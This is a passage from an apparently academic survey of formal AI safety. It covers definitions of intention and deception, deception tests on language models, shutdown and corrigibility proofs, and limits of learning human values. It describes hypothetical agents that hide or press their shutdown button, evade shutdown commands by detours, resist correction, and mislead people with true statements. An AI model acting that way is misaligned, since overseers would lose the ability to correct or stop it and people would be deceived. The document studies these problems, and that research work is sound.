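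The definition distinguishes the two versions of the problem. But in the loop case, whether the agent intended to kill the man depends on whether the modeller uses one variable or two for being hit by the trolley and dying. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer a single variable if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This seems reasonable, but a developer who wanted to show that a robot never intends to kill could use separate variables for the hit and the death.

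Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives we consider. In another of their examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it was another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. The choice of a default action in definitions of harm had a similar effect.

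### Intention as the reason for a choice

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify the variables that an agent intends to affect, then take the intended outcome to be the best one the agent considers possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that this definition can pick out the wrong outcome. In its example, a recommender algorithm shows a user addictive videos to keep him watching. Occasionally he falls asleep with the app running, an outcome the algorithm can't influence but values even more. The older definition implies that the algorithm intends the outcome in which he is asleep, and not the one in which the videos keep him awake and watching.

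Ward and colleagues define intended outcomes directly. Let π be the agent's policy and *O* an outcome of it. The agent intentionally causes *O* if there is some alternative policy π̂ for which

*EU*(π) ≤ *EU*(π̂, with *O* guaranteed),

where *EU* is the agent's expected utility. In other words, the agent would have been at least as happy to do something else if *O* had been going to happen anyway. As before, several outcomes may have to be guaranteed together, because someone might give to charity partly to help people and partly for the tax deduction, when neither reason would have been enough alone. A minimality condition excludes irrelevant outcomes, such as being added to the charity's mailing list. It also excludes circumstances in which guaranteeing the outcome changes nothing, such as when the user is asleep.

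Here is one of their cases, with numbers added. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. The payout is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 6, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage therefore gives him 10 − 6 = 4, and leaving it alone gives him 0.

- If the payout were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would give him 10. This is more than 4, so he intends to get the payout.
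- If the destruction of the car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0. This is less than 4, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

Bob's intention here is what lawyers call direct intent. The law may also hold people responsible for side effects they knew were almost certain, which is called indirect intent. An example is someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out indirect intent, so a robot could be proven never to intend harm in their sense and still knowingly harm every patient on the ward as a side effect.

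Two results follow from the definition. First, an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that it believes it can't influence. If an outcome is the same under every policy, guaranteeing it changes nothing, so it can't be part of the agent's reason for choosing π. Second, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model of the world. The proof is similar, since the outcome must have been different under the alternative policy.

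These results have an awkward consequence, although they sound obviously right. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, knowing that someone else will certainly make sure Smith dies if he doesn't. Smith dies whatever Jones does, so Jones doesn't intentionally cause the death, however much he wants it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula also gives him 0 blameworthiness. They defend this by pointing out that nobody can really be certain of such a backup plan. If we add a variable for the cause of death, Jones does intend Smith to die of poison, but the verdict then again depends on the modeller's choice of variables.

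A third theorem, which may be more useful to engineers, uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if some path of arrows leads from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. If the robot's utility depends only on giving doses on time, and patients' wishes don't affect when doses are given, then the robot doesn't intend to change what a patient wants, whatever the numbers in the model are. It might still change those wishes as a side effect. The proof also assumes that the robot's own model has the same arrows as the diagram. Ward and colleagues prove a converse: for every diagram that contains such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intended.

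### Inferring intentions from behaviour

This definition requires us to know the agent's utility and its model of the world, and for most AI systems we know neither. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome.

The two versions provably agree under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it chooses a policy that maximizes expected utility after any change to its environment. It must also choose π over the alternative π̂ only when π is strictly better. If such an agent switches from π to π̂ when *O* is guaranteed, then π̂ must be at least as good as π in that situation, which is the condition for intention. Conversely, if π̂ is at least as good as π once *O* is guaranteed, then the agent switches to π̂ because of the second assumption.

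The video game CoinRun, in which the goal is to get a coin, illustrates the method. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course to collect them.

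### Deception as intended influence plus a false belief

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt use intention to define deception. The idea is that a deceiver intentionally causes someone to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state the formal version in three conditions. An agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a proposition φ if

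- *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision,
- *T* believes φ, and φ is false, and
- *S* does not believe φ.

Belief also has a behavioural definition here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

Misleading someone by accident doesn't count as deception. If the robot relies on an outdated schedule and tells a patient that her operation is at nine, the third condition fails because the robot believes it too.

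Misleading someone with a true statement counts as deception, because the definition doesn't mention lying. Suppose a patient won't take a drug until her doctor has approved it. The robot tells her that the doctor has looked at her chart, which is true, but the doctor decided against the drug. If the robot said this to get her to take the drug, all three conditions hold. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) gives evidence that this kind of deception matters. It describes an AI character designed to deceive other AI players in a role-playing game. The character used misdirection instead of fabrication in 95.8% of its successful deceptions, so a fact-checker would have missed nearly all of them. The targets were language models, and people may be harder or easier to mislead.

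Bluffing is more complicated. In a game that Sahbane and colleagues analyse, *S* is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only *S* knows which. *S* can defend or retreat, and *T* then decides whether to attack. *T* wants to attack only if *S* is weak. *S* gets 2 points if *T* doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, *S* defends whether it is strong or weak, and *T* attacks only if *S* retreats.

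When *S* is weak, its bluff is deception. Bluffing earns *S* 2 points, while retreating would earn 1 because *T* would attack. If *T* were guaranteed not to attack, retreating would earn 3, so *S* intends to prevent an attack. *T* acts as though it had seen that *S* is strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that *S* is weak, so *T* falsely believes that *S* is strong. *S* doesn't believe this itself, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

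This verdict is debatable. *T* knows that 10% of the agents it faces are weak, and is only acting on that probability. It wouldn't have attacked even without seeing what *S* did, so the bluff only keeps it from learning the truth. The behavioural definition counts acting on a good bet as belief, but many poker players would say they had lost a bet without being deceived.

As stated, the three conditions also don't require *S* to have caused the false belief. Suppose the robot truthfully tells a visitor that visiting hours are over, because it wants him to leave. He leaves, wrongly believing that his wife's condition is stable, and would have stayed if he had known the truth. If the robot knows that she is getting worse, it has deceived him under this definition, even if someone else caused his mistake. Ordinary speakers might call this concealment instead.

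With an exact definition, we can check a system for deception. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks every possible setting of a small game to see whether a policy is deceptive in any of them. They used it as a "shield" during training, so that the agent could adopt a better policy only if it passed the check. They compared the shield with a second method, which cuts the causal link between *S*'s action and *T*'s decision during training so that *S* has no incentive to influence *T*. In the bluffing game, both methods produced the best honest policy. In a second game, *S* could earn points only by telling *T* which of three numbers to bet on, and sometimes did better by naming the wrong one. The shielded agent learned to report honestly, but the agent trained without the causal link learned nothing, because it could score only by influencing *T*.

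The check provides a guarantee relative to the definition, but the games have a single round, *T*'s policy is fixed, and the method needs a safe policy to start from. Checking every setting would quickly become impractical as problems get larger.

### Tests on language models

Ward and colleagues tested the behavioural definition on GPT-4, now an older model. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin instead. Because of this change, the definition counts GPT-4 as having intended to get the user to call for help. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said "banana", but kept trying when the user said "apple".

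Ward, Yang and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024). They used GPT-4 to write 669 questions, 353 about being helpful and 316 about being harmless. Each had two good answers, one neutral answer and two bad ones. For someone struggling to save money, a good answer might be to suggest making a budget. The researchers then asked again, adding that the user had already made a budget. A model passed if it first chose a good answer and then switched to the other good answer or the neutral one. Random guessing would succeed 16% of the time.

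Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, and fine-tuned models did better than those with only basic training. GPT-4, two Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models had nearly perfect scores. However, a model could pass by picking sensible advice and not repeating advice the user had already followed. Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the questions.

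A second test used 915 scenarios in which a slightly unethical step would help with a goal. In one, the user wants a better job, and the only suitable one belongs to their boss. The model could suggest talking about career aspirations or spreading rumours about the boss. A model showed unethical intent if it chose the rumours only when it knew that the boss's job was the only option. No model did this consistently, and several scored about 25%, as random choices would. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4. Ward, Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was less willing to act unethically rather than worse at reasoning, but a low score could also come from failing to see that the rumours would help.

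*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) questions whether tests like these can identify deception, arguing that many apparent examples could be reflexes or responses to cues. A stick insect causes false beliefs, but it isn't a good example of strategic deception. To call a behaviour strategic, we have to know what the system would have done in other situations. A model that role-plays a dishonest character on request may not be trying to deceive the person who asked. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe, so a model that contradicts what it told another user may be sincere both times.

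Starace and colleagues avoid some of these problems by looking for intent in a system's design. They count an outcome as intended if developers built the algorithm to cause it. This works for a game character built to mislead, but it is less useful for the cases they consider especially hard to govern, in which models deceive although nobody designed them to.

### When behaviour doesn't reveal intentions

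The equivalence theorem applies to robustly optimal agents, and language models are not exactly robustly optimal. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough for the theorem to apply approximately. But they don't prove an approximate version, so we don't know how quickly the two definitions diverge as an agent gets worse at adapting.

Both false positives and false negatives are possible. A chatbot whose answers change with any small change in wording would seem to intend whatever the added words described. A robot that gives a drug to lower a fever, but keeps giving it out of habit after the fever has gone, would seem never to have intended to lower the fever.

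Habit is a particular problem for systems that learn by trial and error without a model of the world. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares them with the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account of intent, which requires an agent to want a result, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Training makes a system more likely to repeat actions that led to reward, which resembles acting on a belief. The paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

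The agent's beliefs can make the behavioural test unreliable even if the agent adapts well. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions in French for making the explosive C-4 and asked for an English translation, which it supplied. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. It had changed its behaviour when the outcome was guaranteed, so by the behavioural test it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the new sentence mentioned C-4, in which case the test gives the wrong answer. Or it may have known all along, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the test may be right.

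The formal definition changes one variable and keeps the agent's goals and the rest of its model fixed. A tester can only add a sentence to the agent's input, and that sentence may also reveal a fact, change the agent's priorities, or fail to convince it. Suppose a robot tells a patient that the doctor is coming when she isn't. The robot may believe this and want to inform him, or it may not believe it and want to keep him in bed. We could show the robot a rota with the doctor's visit crossed out. If it still says she is coming, it may be deceiving him, or it may have misread the rota.

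## Accepting correction and shutdown

The definitions of harm and deception depend on choices that people may get wrong. Some researchers therefore focus on ensuring that people can correct a system whose values turn out to be wrong. They call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers. Corrigibility looks much easier to formalize than human values. The two nurses who disagree about morphine can still agree that the robot should stop when someone presses its off button. Corrigibility would also limit the damage from a bad specification, because staff could stop the robot and repair it.

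Most goals conflict with accepting correction and shutdown. A robot that maximizes pain relief has a reason to stay on, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it can't relieve pain when it is off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue that almost any utility function gives an agent such a reason, and may also give it a reason to mislead programmers who want to change its goals.

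### Requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues describe a corrigible agent informally. It at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it even when it modifies itself or builds new systems. They then study a narrower problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The programmers have a utility function *N* for the agent's normal work, which may be flawed, and another function *S* that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a utility function *U* that meets five requirements:

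1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes *N*.

This list leaves out repairing safety measures, and it covers manipulation only when it affects the button. It also takes *S* as given, although "shut down" is vague. Soares and colleagues ask whether a robot constructing a building should stop controlling its heavy machinery at once, even if stopping might endanger people nearby. The same question applies to a ward robot lifting a patient.

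Giving shutdown a fixed value can lead a robot to resist shutdown or to seek it. Suppose a normal day's work is worth 10 to the robot, and there is a 30% chance that staff will press the button. If shutting down is worth 2, the robot expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If hiding the button loses it 1, it can get 9 for certain that way, so it hides the button. If shutting down is worth 20, the robot expects 13, but it could get 20 by alarming the staff until they press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general. If an agent can change the chance of shutdown at some loss to itself, it will resist shutdown when the value of shutdown is low enough and seek it when that value is high enough.

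### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined people guarding an untrustworthy AI with explosives and a detonator. A very intelligent AI would simply try to take control of the detonator, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent instead. Soares and colleagues study a version of his idea for the shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, *U* equals *N*. If someone does, *U* equals *S* + *f*(*a*), where *a* is the agent's earlier action and

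*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | not pressed; *a*] − E[*S* | pressed; *a*].

The correction *f*(*a*) gives the robot the same expected value whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example where shutdown is worth 2, leaving the button alone gives a correction of 8, so the robot expects 10 in both cases. Hiding the button would give it only 9, so it leaves the button alone.

Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then *f*(*a*) is a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change which response is best. They also prove that until then, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximizes *N* and is certain that nobody will press the button. It therefore meets requirement 1 and, on a suitable reading, requirement 5.

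It fails requirement 4, because the agent won't give up anything, however small, to make its successors obey. Suppose the robot is writing software for a fleet of delivery trolleys, and it would take an extra minute to make them stop when someone presses the button. The robot acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to spend the minute. *S* might heavily penalize runaway trolleys, but *f*(*a*) then rises by the same amount and cancels the penalty.

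The agent also fails requirements 2 and 3, because it has an incentive to influence when its button is pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then means that the coin landed heads, so E[*N* | not pressed] is 10. The correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. If an existing arm pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press the button.

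Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. In a structural causal model, we can set the button to "not pressed" without changing the coin, so the arm no longer raises the expected value above 5. They consider the problem with successors harder.

They also explain why programmers shouldn't just add a penalty for manipulation. An agent that still benefits from misleading people will look for ways that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, for instance, requires the victim to have a false belief, so the robot could escape the penalty by keeping a nurse from forming any belief about a fault. Utility indifference has a similar gap, because it removes only some incentives involving the button. If *N* rewards misleading patients to get them to take their medicine, the agent still has a reason to mislead them.

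A later proof in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) concerns a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proof is limited to a large set of "non-hostile universes", because strong enough outside forces could break the layer. Applying it to a real hospital requires the bridging assumption that the hospital belongs to this set.

### The off-switch game

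*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot is considering a drug for a patient. It thinks the drug is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Being off is worth 0. The nurse knows which value is right, but she makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case.

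| Robot's choice | Drug is worth +10 | Drug is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a nurse who never errs | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a nurse who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 9 − 11*e* |

The robot prefers to defer if 9 − 11*e* is more than 7, which means that *e* must be below 2/11, or about 18%.

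The general theorem covers a human who always decides correctly. Let *V* be the value of the action. Deferring is worth E[max(*V*, 0)], because the human allows the action only when it is good. This is never less than E[*V*], the value of acting, or 0, the value of switching off. The advantage of deferring over the better of these is

Δ = min{P(*V* > 0) E[*V* | *V* > 0], P(*V* < 0) E[−*V* | *V* < 0]}.

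For the drug, this is min{9, 2} = 2. So the robot never has a reason to disable its off switch, and if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, it strictly prefers to defer. The robot treats the human's decision as information about what she wants, so nobody has to assign a value to obedience.

The result also depends on the robot's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the action's value defers only to a human who never errs. A nearly certain robot tolerates few mistakes. If it becomes 99% sure that the drug is worth +10, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it defers only if the nurse errs less than 2% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also warns that a robot may not defer if it is too certain and knows that the human is irrational.

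For a robot whose belief about *V* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the formula

Δ = σ² E[π′(*V*)] − |μ| P(*C*).

Here π(*V*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *V*, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions depend strongly on the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human pressed the switch at random. Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because that would make it much less useful.

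Sometimes we wouldn't want the robot to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But people who want corrigibility usually want the robot to obey responsible adults even when it is sure they are wrong, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this. It also doesn't cover manipulation, since the human's decision in this game depends only on the action's true value and the robot can't influence it. The theorem also assumes that her decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

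*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps and includes the original as a special case. Its agent learns from rewards when to ask and when to act, so its incentive to ask doesn't come from uncertainty about what the human wants.

### When the robot's model of human values is wrong

A robot can be uncertain about the details and still be wrong about the general goal. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximizes people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and may be willing to learn from people's reactions, but it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them.

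Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example of this kind of worry. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. The robot also has a 10% chance of containing a programmer's sign error that makes it believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty robot always takes the risky action and ignores any instruction to shut down, because it believes the risky action is better in either case. In 5% of cases the result is −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

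The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot draws correct conclusions about human values from what it observes, so it doesn't apply to a robot with a sign error. Such a robot treats evidence that an action is terrible as evidence that it is excellent. This is a strong objection, since a shutdown button is mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong.

Carey then supposes that programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands. The human can now order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot follows the first order and earns 1, and a faulty one disobeys it but then shuts down and earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can give it the shutdown command, it takes that route. A simple form of utility indifference prevents this only if the detour leaves the robot worse off. If the robot can gain even slightly,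 for instance by reusing the shutdown button's parts, it still takes the detour.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, which works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The robot would also need an incentive to keep the module. Proving that such a module stops the robot on command seems feasible, but the incentive is a property of the rest of the system, which might contain errors.

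### Incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that the problem is not limited to particular designs. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, his agent can press the button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Each option leads to a lottery over histories, which are sequences of actions and states. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, including these four:

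- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which others are available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It satisfies a weakened version of the independence axiom, which roughly says that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change which is better.
- It plans by backward induction, working out its last choice first.

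Thornley proves that an agent that meets all six conditions acts on its preferences between the resulting lotteries. It prevents shutdown if it expects to do more good by continuing to run, and causes shutdown if it expects shutdown to be better. The theorem covers attempts to influence the shutdown button by any means, including persuasion, but not other kinds of correction, such as changing the agent's goals.

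An agent with no preference about when it shuts down would have no reason to interfere with the shutdown. But if a robot is exactly indifferent between stopping at noon and working until evening, one extra useful task in the afternoon makes it prefer the evening. Thornley therefore proposes incomplete preferences, which can leave two options unranked even after a small improvement to one of them. For example, someone choosing between careers in medicine and music may have no preference, and still have none if the medical job pays $100 more.

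Thornley's agent has preferences between histories of the same length but not between histories of different lengths. It also rejects an option that is worse than another at every length. Suppose the agent is a robot that works until evening unless staff shut it down at noon, which has a 50% chance of happening. Hiding the shutdown button would reduce this chance to 10%, but the robot would do one less unit of useful work.

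| | Work done if it stops at noon | Work done if it stops in the evening | Expected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Hide the button | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An agent that maximizes expected work hides the button. Thornley's agent leaves it alone, because hiding it is worse whether the robot stops at noon or in the evening. This reasoning holds only if hiding the button reduces the work the robot does. If the robot could do one more unit of work by using the button's parts, hiding it would be better in both cases, and the agent would hide it. Carey's detour has the same effect here as it had on utility indifference.

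In 2024, Thornley and colleagues tested part of the proposal on simple agents that collected coins in small grids and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. The reward for coins fell if an agent kept choosing episodes of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins effectively within each length. This suggests that training can produce the right pattern of choices in a simple setting. But an agent that is merely indifferent between lengths can also choose at random, and the grids had no overseer to manipulate.

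*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. One of its conditions is that an agent's preferences about ordinary actions and its preferences about shutdown don't depend on each other.

### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also puts some goals strictly above others. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, with weights far enough apart that a lower-priority term can never outweigh a higher-priority one. The example weights below meet the conditions.

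| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| *U*₁ | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 7 |
| *U*₂ | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, negative otherwise | 5 |
| *U*₃ | 1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| *U*₄ | 0 if the agent's choice leaves other goals as achievable as before, −1 otherwise | 3 |
| *U*₅ | Success at the task, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

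If the agent waits, it scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, limits what others can achieve and fails at its task. If it acts without approval, it scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. So waiting is always better. Among agents that wait, one that tells the truth scores at least 7 and one that lies scores at most 4. The same reasoning shows that the best policy first avoids any loss on *U*₄, then maximizes success at the task.

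The proof doesn't assume that the human is rational. Nayebi points out that in one version of the off-switch game, giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait, which can't happen here. But deference follows almost immediately from rewarding the agent more for deferring than for its lower-priority goals. The theorem also requires the agent to ask before every action, so if it were dispensing medication, a nurse would have to approve each tablet.

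The theorem's notion of honesty rules out false statements but not manipulation. In the last step of the proof, the agent predicts how the human will respond to each permitted true message, then sends the one that gets the best response for the task. Suppose the agent is seeking a doctor's approval for a drug. It could truthfully say that the drug helped 80% of patients, or that 2% had a serious reaction. If its measure of success is wrong, it may choose the truth that keeps the doctor from noticing the error. In the 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi answers that *U*₄ blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. This still permits misleading statements whose effects are reversible, such as one that persuades a patient to take a sedative that wears off by morning.

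A corrigible agent can still be useless. If the overseer approves everything, the agent will wait for approval and then carry out even a harmful task. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt gave three conditions that together guarantee a non-negative expected benefit. The agent must obey shutdown commands, the human must give one whenever shutting down would be better in expectation, and immediate shutdown must not have a negative expected value. Nayebi proves that his agent meets the first condition. The second depends on the overseer, and a tired nurse on a night shift may not meet it.

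Real agents would have to learn the five terms from data. Nayebi proves that for a single decision, the probability of acting without approval, lying or causing a loss on *U*₄ is at most a constant times the agent's total error. With the example weights, the constant is about 2.3. The abstract describes the learning errors as mean squared errors, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error in any situation. This is a much stronger assumption, because a system that is accurate on average can be badly wrong in rare cases.

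The result for many decisions is weaker. Unless designers clip the rewards, its conditions hold only if the agent's discount factor is below 1/3, which means that a reward two steps away counts for less than a ninth of its value. With a discount factor of 0.3, the bound over ten steps also multiplies the error by more than 70,000. The accompanying guarantee of net benefit is informative only if the agent's worst expected success at the task is at least as high as the maximum possible success, which is almost never true. Nayebi defines the action of creating a successor so that it copies the five terms. This meets the fourth requirement by definition, but it wouldn't cover trolley software that the robot wrote in some other way.

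Nayebi also considers an agent that an attacker has altered. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, we can build an agent that runs the program and resists shutdown if the program ever finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such agents would violate corrigibility could also tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. The result is closely related to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general algorithm for nearly all questions about what programs do. It may still be possible to prove that a particular agent is corrigible, just as the dose-limit proof worked for one controller.

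Nayebi claims that an efficient randomized check exists for an agent's behavior over a limited number of steps. The check simulates the agent many times and certifies it if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter. This works if every run is the same, because the true rate is then either 0 or 1. But an agent that resisted shutdown in one run out of ten would usually pass.

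## Human values: what can be proved about learning and approximating them

An off switch can limit the damage from a wrong utility function, but the robot still needs a utility function for its normal work, and both formal definitions of harm require one for the patient. Many researchers hope an AI system could learn such a function from people, so that nobody has to write down what human values are.

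Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment, using a scheme drawn partly from philosophy, anthropology and sociology. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead, which can reduce a complicated concept to a choice between two options. When a nurse chooses between two draft condolence letters, for example, the record of her choice leaves out her reasons.

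The theorems in this area make a similar simplification by assuming that a person's values are a function that gives a number to each state or action. The positive results help only if this assumption is roughly right. The negative results depend less on it, because values too rich to be captured by such a function are unlikely to be easier to learn.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

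Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, if every action earns zero reward, every policy is optimal, so this reward function fits any behaviour.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are better than others. Potential shaping, a less obvious change, is also harmless. Suppose a nurse has a discount factor of 0.99, and we add three rewards to her reward function: 990 for entering the linen cupboard, −10 for each further step she stays, and −1,000 for leaving. However long she stays, these add up to zero after discounting, so they don't affect what she does.

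Ambiguity can also come from limited observation. If the ward stocks only two painkillers, we can't learn from the nurse's choices how she would rate a third. In principle, we could resolve this by watching her in many different environments, as long as she always acts optimally. People don't always act optimally, which causes a deeper problem.

### An agent and its exact opposite

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is her reward function, and *p* is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skills, biases and mistakes. A pair fits her if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the policy she follows. They generously assume that the learner already knows π, so it can predict what she would do in every situation.

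Even with this knowledge, the learner can't rule out any reward function, because for every *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. The nurse might value anything and act as she does purely out of habit.

Suppose Ana gives a strong painkiller to a patient in severe pain, when she could have given a weak one or nothing. Here are two opposite reward functions:

| Action | *R*: Ana values relief | −*R*: Ana values pain |
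|---|---|---|
| Strong painkiller | 3 | −3 |
| Weak painkiller | 1 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Ana gives the strong painkiller if she values relief and picks the action with the highest reward, but also if she values pain and is so irrational that she always picks the action with the lowest reward. More generally, suppose a planner *p* with reward function *R* produces a person's behaviour π, and let −*p* be the planner that responds to any reward function as *p* responds to its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so every explanation of a person's behaviour has an exact opposite that fits equally well. Asking Ana what she values doesn't help, because her speech is part of her behaviour and both explanations agree about everything she says.

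*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. No data could distinguish the theories, but this wouldn't matter in practice because we could use either one. The choice does matter for preferences, because a robot built to help Ana will relieve pain if it uses the first explanation and withhold painkillers if it uses the second.

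Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to estimate how bad a mistake could be. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy gets. If the robot can't rule out any reward function, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy has a million bits. We can generate her policy from any pair that fits her by applying the planner to the reward function. If this instruction takes 100 bits, no such pair can have a program shorter than 999,900 bits. But we can also start from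 the policy and build a useless pair, such as "Ana values nothing and does this by reflex". If that takes another 100 bits, the shortest program for the useless pair has at most 1,000,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the shortest possible for any pair that fits her.

We can't use simplicity to distinguish Ana from her opposite either, because adding just two minus signs to the program turns one explanation into the other. This part of the argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character and all others are extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages that can express operations like negation briefly.

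Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. They argue that it has to specify each human bias precisely. In one experiment, for instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both within and between cultures, about what counts as rational. The result about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture.

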